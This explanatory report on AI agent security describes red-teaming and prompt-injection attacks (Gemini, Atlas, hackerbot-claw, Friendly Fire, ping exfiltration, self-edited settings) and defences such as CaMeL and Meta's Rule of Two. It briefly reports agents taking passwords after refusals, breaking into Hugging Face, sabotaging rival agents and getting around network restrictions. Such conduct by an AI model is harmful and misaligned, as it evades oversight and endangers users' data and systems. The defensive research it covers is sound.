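Behavioural detection struggles because harmless agents already look suspicious. Sophos, a security company, examined which of its blocking rules ordinary AI agents triggered on customers' machines. Rules against credential theft made up the largest share, and the most common of these is triggered when a program decrypts login data stored in a browser. An agent may do this to use a website on its owner's behalf. A company tired of these alerts may exempt its agents from the rule, and would then miss an agent that takes a password without permission.

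The agent's task does help defenders predict where trouble is likely to start. Each of Irregular's attacks followed a refusal, whether a restricted page, an antivirus warning or a blocked post. Mythos 5 turned to the software project after its first attempts at the exercise had failed. In the example of 10,000 tasks a day, a security team that watched what agents did after being refused permission would have 200 tasks to examine. It could narrow these down by looking for agents that use credentials nobody issued to them, which is suspicious whatever their reasons. The credential check wouldn't have caught the agents that hid the password in a post, since they used only the tools they had.

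## AI agents as defenders, and how they are turned

If attackers use agents that work all night and retry within seconds, defenders may need agents that can keep up. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) makes the usual case for defensive agents. Security work consists largely of constant monitoring and long chains of decisions, which suit agents, and the world is short of almost four million security workers. Hugging Face was already using a language model to sort its security warnings when the July intrusion began.

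Defenders use AI in two ways. A developer can train an AI to attack the developer's own product, then retrain the product to resist the attacks it finds. An organisation can also use an agent to screen for threats, such as by checking code that strangers submit. That agent has to read what attackers write, so attackers can try to turn it against the organisation.

### Google's attacks on Gemini

Red teaming means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. People used to do this by hand, but they can't write enough attacks to retest every new version of a model. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind automated the work.

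In each test conversation, the user reveals a secret, such as a passport number, and then asks Gemini to summarise an email or calendar invitation. The attacker wrote that email or invitation and hid an instruction in it to send them the secret. The attacker doesn't know the secret or the rest of the conversation, so the same instruction has to work in many conversations. The attack succeeds only if Gemini uses its email or calendar tool to send the correct secret.

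Three programs search for injections. Actor-Critic uses one model to write an injection and another to suggest improvements, guided by how likely the target was to obey. Beam Search adds random text to a plain request and keeps whatever makes the target more likely to obey. TAP uses only the target's output and measures how close that output came to the tool call the attacker wants. At least one of the three succeeded in over 70% of conversations in every setting against an undefended Gemini 2.0, and finding a highly successful injection cost less than $10.

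The researchers then used these attacks to make training data for Gemini 2.5. A fourth program rewrote the successful injections into many thousands of new ones. For each, the researchers produced a reply that ignored the injection and did what the user had asked, and they trained the model on those replies. They included attacks on the email tool but not the calendar tool, to test whether the model would also learn to resist attacks on the calendar tool.

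The attack success rate fell from 92% to 18% on a set of 1,799 prompts with injections built to beat Gemini 2.0. None of the tools in that set had appeared in the training data, so the model had learned something fairly general. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Google would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if it had stopped testing there. They then reran the search programs against Gemini 2.5. The table below shows how often the best injection stole a passport number.

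| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues summarise this as an average reduction of about 47%, measured in percentage points. But an attacker would use the best method, which still worked 94.6% of the time on the calendar tool. Finding that injection took 2,160 queries, half as many as against Gemini 2.0. The training nearly eliminated random-text attacks, helped moderately on the tool it covered, and did little against TAP on the tool it left out.

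The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the training, because Gemini 2.5 was more capable in other ways. Shi and colleagues found that models which follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack, and they suspect this partly offset the gains. Google has since replaced both models, and its current products also have protections outside the model, so the rates are better evidence about the method than about those products.

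A short warning after the untrusted data, telling the model not to reveal private information, worked better than the training. It cut TAP's success rate on the calendar tool to 10.8% for Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% for Gemini 2.5. But the warning can interfere with legitimate tasks, because users sometimes want an agent to share private details, for instance to book a flight. It might also be less effective against a longer search, since Nasr and colleagues broke other defences that add text to the prompt.

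The researchers attacked eight add-on defences on Gemini 2.0, using injections built against the undefended model and others tailored to each defence. The tailored injections did at least as well in 16 of 24 pairings of attack and defence. The untailored injections did better in the other eight, perhaps because the defence hindered the search for tailored injections without really protecting the model. A tester who tried only tailored attacks would therefore have overrated some defences too.

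Shi and colleagues conclude that training will never make a model immune, because nobody can list every possible attack. They want training to be one of several layers of defense.

### An attacker trained for the Atlas browser

ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, has an agent mode in which an AI agent clicks and types for the user, often while logged in to the user's accounts. In December 2025, OpenAI shipped a security update after its own automated attacker found a new class of prompt injections. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains how the attacker works.

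The attacker is a language model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each injection that worked. Before the attacker chooses an injection, it can test a draft in a simulator, which runs the browser agent on the draft and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions. The attacker then revises the draft and tests it again, several times.

OpenAI chose this method because serious attacks take many steps and the attacker may not find out until the end whether it succeeded. Most earlier automated red teaming got a model to print a forbidden phrase or make one wrong tool call. This attacker could lead the browser agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or hundreds of steps, and it found strategies that OpenAI's human testers had missed.

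In OpenAI's example, the attacker puts a malicious email in the user's inbox. The user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent comes across the email, mistakes its hidden instructions for the user's, and sends the chief executive a resignation letter in the user's name.

When the attacker finds a new kind of attack, OpenAI trains the browser agent to resist it, then runs the attacker against the retrained agent. It also uses the records of successful attacks to improve monitoring and other safeguards outside the model. OpenAI hopes to find each attack before criminals do. Its advantages include more computing power than most outside attackers have and access to the agent's reasoning, which outsiders can't see.

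But OpenAI published no success rates from before or after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much it helped. Those rates matter because, as the Gemini results show, a model can resist nearly all earlier attacks and still fall to most new ones. Outside attackers also have an advantage because a released model stays the same until its next update.

OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams and expects that neither will ever be fully "solved". Fortune (2025) noted that Brave, a competing browser maker, had published research warning that all AI-powered browsers are vulnerable. OpenAI's advice to users is mostly to limit the agent by staying logged out where possible, checking what it is about to send or buy, and giving it narrow tasks.

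### GPT-Red and a sixfold improvement

In July 2026 OpenAI described GPT-Red, a more general attacker. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026), it sends a prompt to a target model, reads the response and adjusts its next attempt, dropping the attacks that fail and developing the ones that work. OpenAI trained it alongside a varied group of defending models, so each side had to keep up with the other.

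Practising against varied opponents should expose more mistakes than KataGo's self-play did, but the attacker may still miss things a person would think of.

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers on scenarios GPT-Red hadn't been trained on. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the people in 13%. The opposite happened a year earlier in a contest run by Nasr and colleagues, where people as a group clearly beat automated search. The two comparisons used different tests, and such results depend heavily on how many people take part and how long they try. GPT-Red's success rate on unfamiliar scenarios makes it useful to a developer whether or not the best people could match it.

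OpenAI also used GPT-Red in training GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Hacker News (2026), OpenAI claims that this model failed a sixth as often as GPT-5.5, released four months earlier, on a benchmark of direct prompt injections. An injection is usually called direct when the user types it, so the figure may not hold for instructions hidden in web pages or code. Even if it does, an attacker could offset the improvement by making about six times as many attempts, provided the attempts are independent.

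Resistance to prompt injection also doesn't keep a model from causing harm on its own. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI calls its most robust model yet against prompt injection, was one of the two models that broke into Hugging Face the same month, and no prompt injection was involved.

### A bot that attacked code reviewers

The best evidence on AI guards under real attack comes from GitHub, where people share and develop software. Anyone can propose a change to a public project, and many projects automatically run small programs, called workflows, on each proposal, for example to test the new code. A badly configured workflow may run a stranger's code with the project's permissions.

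Between 21 February and 2 March 2026, a GitHub account named hackerbot-claw looked for such workflows and exploited them. *hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026) traces the campaign from public logs. Sharma co-founded StepSecurity, which sells protection against such attacks, but one of the targets, the monitoring company Datadog, has published its own account of the part it saw. The attacker's profile described it as an autonomous agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. The companies that investigated mostly accept this description, though a person may have been more involved than it suggests. GitHub has since removed the account, according to InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* (2026).

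Most of the attacks used known mistakes in workflows and did not involve AI on the defending side, but they were adaptive. The attacker made six attempts on one popular project over 18 hours. The first four failed for technical reasons, and the last two gave the attacker a credential that allowed changes to the project. At Trivy, a widely used security scanner, the attacker stole a more powerful credential, which someone then used to delete years of published releases and replace the project with an empty one.

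Two of the targets used AI models to read what strangers sent. One of them, a project called ambient-code, had Claude review proposed changes. The attacker rewrote the project's instruction file for Claude so that Claude would alter another file, save the change and post a comment approving the proposal. Claude refused and posted a warning. The attacker then tried a subtler version, written to look like ordinary review policy, and Claude refused that too. Pillar Security, another security company, calls this the only control in the campaign that stopped an attack as it happened.

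*When an AI agent came knocking* (Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper) describes an attack on Datadog, where a Claude-based workflow assigns bug reports to teams. The attacker submitted two false reports with hidden instructions to relabel every open report and to edit the file that lists who is responsible for the code. The attacker had evidently seen the workflow's defensive instructions, because it named one of them and told Claude to ignore it. Claude recognised both injections and did not follow them.

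Four refusals in four attempts is encouraging but weak evidence, because injections that worked half the time would still fail four times in a row with a probability of one in 16. These injections were also fairly blunt, and the attacker gave up after two attempts on each model, though it had made six on the popular project. Hamsen and colleagues cite Anthropic's own tests, in which an attacker with 100 attempts had a 21.7% chance of getting an injection past Claude Opus 4.6, and one with only ten attempts had a 58.4% chance against the smaller Haiku 4.5. If the attempts were independent, about one in 400 would succeed against Opus and one in 12 against Haiku. More than 10,000 public workflows use Claude in this way, so an attacker who fails against one can try many others.

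Both projects had also limited what the model could do. The ambient-code reviewer could read proposals and post comments but couldn't change files, so Claude could not have carried out the first two orders even if it had been fooled. It could still have posted the false approval, which might have misled a person into accepting the change. At Datadog, a successful injection would not have given the attacker any sensitive credentials or a way to add code.

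### Seventeen seconds to run, 33 to detect

Datadog also uses language models to look for malicious code in the nearly 10,000 proposed changes it receives each week, most of which people could not examine closely. When the models classify a change as malicious, the system alerts Datadog's security team.

On 27 February the system correctly raised an alert 33 seconds after hackerbot-claw proposed its first change to a Datadog project. But the attacker's command had already started running in a vulnerable workflow after 17 seconds. The alert did not stop the command, which failed because of the attacker's mistake or bad luck.

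Eighteen minutes later the attacker proposed a corrected version. The same workflow was still active, and this time the command worked. Within about two minutes the attacker had added a harmless change on a side branch, a separate copy of the code. The attack got no further because Datadog's rules stop any workflow from changing the main copy or approving its own proposals. Datadog released a fix for the workflow about 11 hours after the first attempt.

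The AI guard detected the attack correctly, and a permission rule contained it. If the first alert had automatically switched off the workflow, it could have prevented the second attempt. That would have been fairly safe here, because a false alarm would only have delayed some documentation updates. Automatic shutdown would be a harder choice for a system that customers depend on.

The campaign also turned agents that had no defensive role. According to Pillar Security, the attacker broke into Trivy and then published a malicious add-on for a popular code editor. On a developer's computer, the add-on started any AI coding assistants it could find, with their safety prompts relaxed, and told them to collect login keys and send them out. The attack relied on the access the assistants already had to the developer's files.

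### Friendly Fire

An agent that checks code for security flaws sometimes needs to run programs. This makes it more useful than an agent that only reads code, but also more dangerous if someone fools it. In July 2026 Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf demonstrated Friendly Fire, an attack on such agents. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation often critical of the AI industry, presents the work together with a policy brief in *Double Agents* (2026).

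Milanov and Khlaaf tested two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code (with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8) and OpenAI's Codex (with GPT-5.5). Both ran in a mode where a classifier approves the commands it labels safe and the agent asks a person only about the others. Users have to switch this mode on, but the researchers otherwise kept the standard set-up.

Researchers added a few files to a copy of geopy, a common open-source library for looking up map coordinates. The files made it look as if a proper security check of the library included running a certain program, which was really the attacker's. When the researchers asked an AI agent to test the library's security, it read the files, concluded that the program was safe and part of the job, and ran it without asking anyone. An attacker would then control a program on the user's computer.

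The added files contained nothing that looked like an attack on the agent. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether the library contained prompt injections, both answered no. Claude Code had earlier caught a much cruder injection, in which the maintainer of another library told agents to delete its code. Hackerbot-claw had written orders that a model could recognise as such, whereas Friendly Fire gave the agent a plausible fact about its task and let it draw the wrong conclusion. The fake error message in the experiments by Triedman and colleagues worked in much the same way.

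Stronger models noticed some of the signs. In some runs, Sonnet 5 worked out that the added files didn't belong to the original library, and Opus 4.8 saw that the program didn't match the code it supposedly came from, but both ran the program anyway. Better detection alone would not have helped in those runs, because the models already had the information they needed and didn't act on it.

The AI Now Institute says the researchers repeated the attack "numerous times, with success" on these models, but it doesn't give a success rate. That is enough to show that the attack is real, but someone deciding whether to use these agents would want to know how often it works. According to The Hacker News (2026), the security company Tenet reported an 85% success rate for a related attack that plants a fake bug report.

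The attack transferred unusually well. Milanov and Khlaaf wrote it for Sonnet 4.6, and it worked unchanged on the other three models, including one from a different company. In tests by Jain and colleagues, inputs that succeeded on one model worked on another only 12% of the time. Perhaps a false but plausible claim transfers better than wording tuned to one model's quirks. Milanov and Khlaaf didn't test GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that OpenAI had trained with GPT-Red.

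The demonstration stops once the program has started, without trying to take over the rest of the machine or break out of a sandbox. Nobody has reported criminals using the attack. AI Now informed both vendors, although their programmes for reporting security flaws don't cover it. Neither vendor had answered a request for comment when ITPro published *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against*. There is no patch because the agents behaved as designed.

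### AI Now's advice and the case against it

AI Now and the companies agree on more than their tone suggests. OpenAI expects never to fully solve prompt injection, and Google expects that training will never make a model immune. AI Now goes further and argues that the way models are built prevents them from reliably separating data from instructions. Nobody has yet shown a model that can do this, although four vulnerable models don't prove that no future model could.

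OpenAI wants to keep lowering the risk while people use the agents, but the AI Now Institute advises organisations not to use agents for cyber defence, national security or critical infrastructure at all. More generally, it advises against letting any agent read untrusted data if the agent can run arbitrary code or reach sensitive systems, or if people base security decisions on the agent's output.

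AI Now doesn't accept human approval as a solution, because people tire of approving commands much as analysts tire of alerts, and a developer without security training wouldn't recognise the dangerous command. Approving every step also defeats the purpose of an agent that works alone. AI Now also doubts sandboxes, because researchers have found ways to escape Claude Code's sandbox this year.

Part of this advice follows directly from the experiment. An agent that can run any command on a computer holding valuable credentials should not check strangers' code there. The danger came from the review, because nothing in the library ever used the attacker's program. A developer who installed the library without checking it would have been unharmed, unless they followed the same false instructions by hand.

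The rest of the advice goes beyond the evidence. Vaughan (2026), in *The Friendly Fire Exploit*, argues that Codex's default settings would have blocked the attack. If so, that supports keeping those settings, though people switch to the more automatic mode because the defaults interrupt them. Sandboxes have had flaws in the past, but an attacker who needs a second, unknown flaw to escape one has a much harder job. Milanov and Khlaaf didn't attempt such an escape.

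A blanket ban would rule out useful defenses such as Datadog's. Its models read untrusted code and inform security decisions, which AI Now advises against, yet they gave the security team a correct warning within a minute. Eljan Mahammadli of the AI company Polygraf similarly told ITPro that Friendly Fire shouldn't rule out AI for defensive work. Both he and Datadog, which sells security software, have a commercial interest in that view.

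An AI reviewer's mistakes are more dangerous when a company lets it approve changes, because no person has to check its decision. Datadog's models can raise an alarm, but a person must still approve each proposal. If an attacker fools the models, Datadog is roughly as safe as it would have been without them, provided its staff don't start treating the lack of an alarm as proof of safety. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 both declared the doctored library free of injections, and a reviewer that couldn't run anything could have given the same false assurance.

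AI Now's caution is easiest to defend for operators of safety-critical systems, its main audience. A software company can restore a damaged project from a backup, but a power station operator might not be able to recover from even one successful attack. One success in 400 attempts is a poor safety record when the attacker decides how many attempts to make.

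## Limiting what an agent can do, whatever it is told

Attackers will sometimes fool the model, so the software around it has to limit what a fooled model can do. An old principle in computer security, least privilege, is to give each program only the permissions its task requires. This is harder to do for an agent than for an ordinary program. A calendar app needs the same permissions every day, but an agent that books a flight in the morning may edit the company accounts in the afternoon, and a login that covers both jobs gives the agent more access than either one requires.

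CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, determines what an agent can do separately for each request. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) wrote that he had seen "alarmingly little progress" on prompt injection in two and a half years, and he welcomed CaMeL as the exception.

### One model plans, another reads

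Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, had proposed splitting an assistant between two language models, so that the one with tools never reads a stranger's email. CaMeL builds on this idea. It has four parts, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues explain in *CaMeLoT* (2026):

1. The planner is a language model that sees the user's request and a description of the available tools, but no emails, documents or web pages. It writes a short program, in a cut-down version of Python, that sets out every step of the task.
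2. The reader is a language model that sees untrusted text but has no tools. The program calls it to extract something specific, such as a date or an email address.
3. The interpreter is ordinary software that runs the program. It labels every value with where it came from and who may read it, and keeps track of which values went into making each new one.
4. The policies are short rules that the interpreter consults before it uses a tool. Each policy looks at the values about to go into the tool, checks their labels and answers "allow" or "deny". One policy, for example, lets the agent change a password only if the new password came from the user.

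The planner never reads an untrusted document, so no document can add a step to the plan. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this control-flow integrity. An attacker can still influence which of the planned steps the program takes. For example, if the plan is to send a reminder when an invoice is overdue, a false date on the invoice can trigger the reminder.

### Sending the notes to Bob

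Suppose a user asks an agent to find the notes from Monday's meeting and send them to Bob. The planner doesn't know Bob's address but expects the notes to contain it, so it writes:

```
notes = find_document("Monday meeting")
address = reader("Find Bob's email address", notes)
send_email(address, notes)
```

An attacker who can edit the notes might try three things:

| What the attacker adds to the notes | What happens | What stops the attack |
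|---|---|---|
| An order to forward all recent emails | The planner never sees the order, and the reader can't send email | The separation of the two models |
| A false address for Bob | The reader returns the attacker's address, and the program tries to send the notes there | The policy on sending email |
| A false sales figure | Bob receives the false figure | Nothing |

CaMeL needs policies as well as two models because the false address doesn't change the plan, which still sends one email to whatever address the reader finds. But the interpreter has labelled the address as coming from the notes, which other people can edit. If the policy accepts only recipients named by the user or listed in the company's address book, the interpreter refuses to send the email. CaMeL doesn't have to recognise the false address as an attack, so making it more convincing doesn't help the attacker. According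 to TechSpot, CaMeL can also ask the user to confirm a doubtful action instead of blocking it.

The policy would block the email even if the notes contained Bob's real address, because it checks the address's source, not its accuracy. A better plan would take Bob's address from the address book. The false sales figure gets through because the policy restricts only the recipient. A stricter policy could forbid sending anything that a stranger might have edited, but the agent could then forward hardly any notes.

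### Security and lost work

CaMeL has worked well in AgentDojo's simulated office, including against injections tailored to the defence. In *AutoDojo*, fixed injections succeeded 50.4% of the time against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash, and generated ones 34.7%. With CaMeL or another defence, DRIFT, both rates were mostly below 3% on the tested models.

These limits can stop an agent from completing ordinary tasks. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks without any attacks, using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. CaMeL completed 49. In 22 others the plan didn't do what the user wanted, and in at least 17 a policy blocked a harmless task. They didn't run the same model without CaMeL, so these figures don't show how many of the failures CaMeL caused. A stronger planner would probably write fewer bad plans, and might find a permitted way to do some of the blocked tasks.

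Peters-Gill and colleagues did make that comparison, on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks in which one agent delegates to four specialists. Running every agent with CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the loss was 13.4 points.

Much of the difficulty is that the planner has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any. An ordinary agent can look at an unfamiliar table and then decide which column it needs. CaMeL worked reasonably well only after the researchers added a description of every tool's output format. They ran these tests with no policies, so the loss comes from planning in advance, and real policies would probably increase it.

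### When one agent's data becomes another's instructions

CaMeL protects a single agent, but its guarantee can fail when several CaMeL agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team with one agent that reads a database, another that sends messages, and an orchestrator that directs them. The user asked the team to summarize all job applicants and send the summary to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. The researchers hid an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

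The database agent and the orchestrator followed their original plans because their planners never received the database's contents. But the orchestrator wrote the summary into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated that request as its user's instruction, so its planner followed the hidden order and added a step that emailed the data out. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that, under mild assumptions, any team of two or more such agents with a tool that returns untrusted data has the same vulnerability for some user request.

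Their fix, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into instructions, which the receiving agent's planner reads, and data, which the agent's program can use but the planner can't see. The interpreter refuses any request whose instructions depend on a tool's output, and it preserves the data's labels as the data passes from agent to agent.

On a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% probably understates the danger, because the injections came with the benchmark, and an attacker who knew about the gap could target it, as the researchers did with the job applicants. On AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL lowered scores by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

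### Rules about the order of steps

A CaMeL policy applies to one action at a time, so it can't easily express a rule about the whole task. A company might want its security agent to disconnect a computer from the network only after a person approves, and to close every incident ticket it opens. A check on each tool call doesn't naturally cover the second rule, because the agent breaks it by failing to make a call.

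CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the planner's program before any of it runs. It turns the program into a map of possible steps, then uses a tool called a model checker to examine every path through the map for one that breaks a rule. If it finds one, it sends that path back to the planner to guide a new plan.

The researchers wrote seven unsafe plans for a security agent, such as one that skipped the approval and one that left a ticket open. CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. They chose the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the result measures what CaMeLoT adds but not how often real plans break such rules. CaMeLoT could fully reproduce only 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo security policies, partly because some checks depend on facts known only when the program runs, such as who has access to a shared file when the agent sends it.

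### Meta's Rule of Two

Adopting CaMeL means rebuilding an agent around an interpreter. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers developers something they can apply with a checklist. In the wording that Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) reproduces, an agent should have no more than two of three properties in any one session:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs
- it can access sensitive systems or private data
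- it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, such as having a person approve its actions, according to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*. Meta presents the rule as a stopgap until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

Meta's example is Email-Bot, an assistant that summarises new messages, searches the inbox and sends replies. It has all three properties, so a stranger could email it instructions to find a password reset message and forward it. The developer could let the bot read mail only from known contacts, hide the old inbox from it, or have it draft replies for the owner to send. Any of these changes would block this theft, but the owner would lose something they wanted from the bot.

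A diagram that goes with the rule marks every pair of properties as "safe", but an agent with no access to private data can still do harm if it reads strangers' text and can act on it. For example, ambient-code's reviewer might have posted a false approval. The rule also wasn't designed for agents that attack without any injection. It allows an agent that reads only trusted text to have both of the other properties, and Anthropic's three rival translation agents were in roughly that position when they sabotaged each other.

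Counting properties by session leaves another gap if the agent keeps a memory. An attacker can plant an instruction there in one session, and it can take effect in a later session that includes no text from strangers. The developer would therefore have to count the memory as an untrustworthy input.

### Five principles and three attacks

An attacker could already exploit ChatGPT's memory in this way in 2024. A malicious document or website planted instructions in the Mac app's "Memories" feature, and the app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker's server. It hid the text in the address of an invisible image. This is one of eleven attacks that *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) analyses. The paper, by researchers from Google, Nvidia, several US universities and two security groups, argues that developers should treat the model as an untrusted component, as an operating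 system treats the programs it runs. It sets out five principles:

- **Least privilege:** the agent has only the permissions its current task needs.
- **Tamper resistance:** the agent can't alter the software and settings that enforce its limits.
- **Complete mediation:** the enforcing software checks every request, and no route goes around it.
- **Secure information flow:** private data doesn't reach places it shouldn't, even indirectly.
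- **Human weak link:** the design allows for people who misread a prompt or set a permission wrongly.

The invisible image attack violated the principle of secure information flow, as the other ten attacks did in some form. It also worked only if the app could contact any server at any time, whatever the user had asked for.

In another case, an instruction hidden in a code file told Claude Code to read a developer's secret keys and send them out with ping. Claude Code normally asked for approval before running commands that could contact unknown computers, but ping was exempt. Before ping contacts a computer, it looks up the computer's name, and the attacker's instruction put the stolen keys into that name. As with the ping tool that Lupinacci and colleagues tested, the permission allowed the command without restricting what the agent could pass to it.

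The third attack involved Amp, a coding agent that could edit its own settings file. An attacker could use a prompt injection to make Amp add commands to the list it could run without approval, and could then run code through it. The paper recommends locking such files and requiring human approval for any change.

The paper explains these attacks after the fact and reports no test of an agent built on all five principles. It says the principles "could have prevented" the attacks, but acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to apply some of them fully to agents.

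### Choosing the answer most agents support

CaMeL and the five principles limit an agent's actions. When several agents answer the same question, a system can also limit how much any one of them influences the result. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (Wang, Chen and Gong, 2026) considers a manager agent that gives each part of a task to a group of agents with the same role, then combines their answers. The attacker controls a few agents in the group, perhaps because an untrustworthy company supplied them. These agents can say anything and coordinate with each other. In the worst case, the attacker also knows the honest agents' answers and how the manager combines them.

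The method, SecMAS, converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that software can measure how similar any two answers are. If at most f of the m agents are malicious, each answer's score is the sum of its similarities to the m − f − 2 answers closest to it. The manager uses the answer with the highest score.

Suppose two of ten agents are malicious, so each answer's score is the sum of its similarities to its six closest neighbours. If honest answers have a similarity of 0.95 to one another, each scores 6 × 0.95 = 5.7. If the two malicious answers are identical to each other but have a similarity of 0.6 to the honest ones, each scores 1 + 5 × 0.6 = 4. To score higher, the malicious agents have to give answers closer to the honest ones, which makes their answers less harmful.

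Wang, Chen and Gong prove a guarantee in two parts. The chosen answer's similarity to the correct answer is above

1 − C²ε, where C = 1 + 2√((m − f − 2)/(m − 2f − 1)),

with a probability of more than 1 − m·exp(−ε²/2σ²). Here ε is a margin of error, and σ measures how far honest answers tend to stray from the correct one. A similar result limits how close the chosen answer can come to one the attacker picked in advance.

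The guarantee is useful only if honest agents are almost always right. With ten agents, two of them malicious, C² is about 10.2. If honest answers have a similarity of about 0.95 to the correct one (ε = 0.05), the guaranteed similarity is only 0.49. A guarantee of 0.9 would require honest answers with a similarity of about 0.99. With four malicious agents, C² rises to 25, and with five the formula no longer applies.

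SecMAS did much better in tests than the guarantee requires. The attack used a language model to write false answers, try them on a copy of the system and revise them for up to 15 rounds. It succeeded up to 100% of the time against other ways of combining answers, but hardly ever against SecMAS, even when the attacker knew the method and saw the honest answers. In these tests, two of the ten agents in one group were malicious, and the tasks had clear correct answers.

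The weak point of SecMAS is its assumption that most agents are honest. If all ten agents read the same poisoned web page, most of them may make the same mistake, and SecMAS would then favour the wrong answer. Running ten agents also costs about ten times as much as running one. The method protects only the combined answer, so a malicious agent that can run commands may do damage before the manager compares their answers.

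### Writing the policy

A policy protects against an attack only if somebody has written it correctly. "Don't share sensitive data" is clear enough to an employee, but software needs rules that specify which files are sensitive, who counts as an outsider and whether a summary of a sensitive file is sensitive too. These details also change with the task. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists translating such instructions into exact, checkable rules as an open research problem.

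A company could have a language model judge each action instead. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (Ge, 2026) tested five models in this role, and they stopped 93% to 98.5% of the harmful tool calls caused by prompt injections and poisoned documents. But this defense depends on the model recognizing harmful actions, rather than on fixed limits on what the agent may do. The best model that could run locally also blocked roughly 10% to 20% of harmless calls, and the tests didn't include attackers who adapt. Ge's full design typically delayed each call by about a second, nearly all of it due to the judging model. The sandbox, narrow permissions and logging together added about 18 milliseconds.

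Labels accumulate as an agent combines data. When a model writes a weekly report from 20 files, nobody can tell which file influenced which sentence, so the safe choice is to give the report all 20 files' labels. If an outsider wrote one file and only two managers may read another, the whole report becomes untrusted and only those two managers may see it. After a few such steps, nearly all the data has nearly every label, and the policies block most of the agent's work.

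### Work that depends on a stranger's text

An agent can't fully plan some tasks before it reads untrusted text. If a user asks it to "follow the installation steps on the supplier's website", it has to read the website to learn the steps. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which adapts the approach to agents that operate a computer through its screen, acknowledges that separating planner and reader does not solve the problem when untrusted data specifies the actions.

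*Learning to Inject* (2026), which trains a model to write prompt injections, makes a related criticism. It accepts that CaMeL-style planning prevents injections from influencing the sequence of actions, but argues that such designs give up the flexibility that makes agents useful. That is fair for open-ended research or debugging, but less so for paying invoices or sorting expenses, where the steps are much the same each time. Willison (2025) explains in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that the designs in a paper by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues deliberately stop an agent from solving arbitrary tasks.

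A system can also make exceptions. For example, a user might read and approve the supplier's installation steps, and the planner may then treat those steps, but nothing else on the website, as instructions. This works if the user can tell a good step from a bad one.

### Approval prompts

Meta, CaMeL and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* all fall back on human approval for the hard cases, so it matters how many there are. In the test by Nikolaou and colleagues, policies blocked at least 17 of 97 harmless tasks. An office agent that did 200 tasks a day and asked for approval at that rate would interrupt its owner 35 times a day. If one task in 1,000 contained a real attack, the owner would see about 175 harmless prompts for each attack and would probably approve the attack too.

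A prompt more specific than "Allow email?" gives the user a reason to look, for example "Send the notes to an address found in the notes, which isn't in your address book?" A planner that looks Bob up in the address book never needs to ask. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites recent work in which agents that plan this way made fewer approval requests without becoming less useful.

### Flaws in the enforcing software

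All of these limits depend on software that can have bugs or be set up badly. When Ge examined OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, in March 2026, its sandbox was off by default. Add-ons declared their own permissions, and nothing checked whether they kept to them. A hijacked agent could also delete the logs of its own actions.

The strongest objection to relying on permission rules is that a capable agent will find flaws in them by itself, as OpenAI's agents did when they used a package service to get around their network restrictions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that the service broke the principles of least privilege, complete mediation and secure information flow, so its failure doesn't show that containment is impossible. This is true, but easier to say afterwards, since almost any escape will turn out to have broken one of these principles.

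Permission rules have an advantage over training. People can read and check them, and tightening a rule never permits an action the old rule blocked, provided the enforcement works. Retraining a model doesn't guarantee this. Tighter rules can still do harm in other ways, as the ban on passing did in Go.

Software that enforces limits on an agent is easier to check when it is small. CaMeL's interpreter accepts only a restricted form of Python, which gives an attacker fewer features to exploit than a general-purpose shell or package service would.
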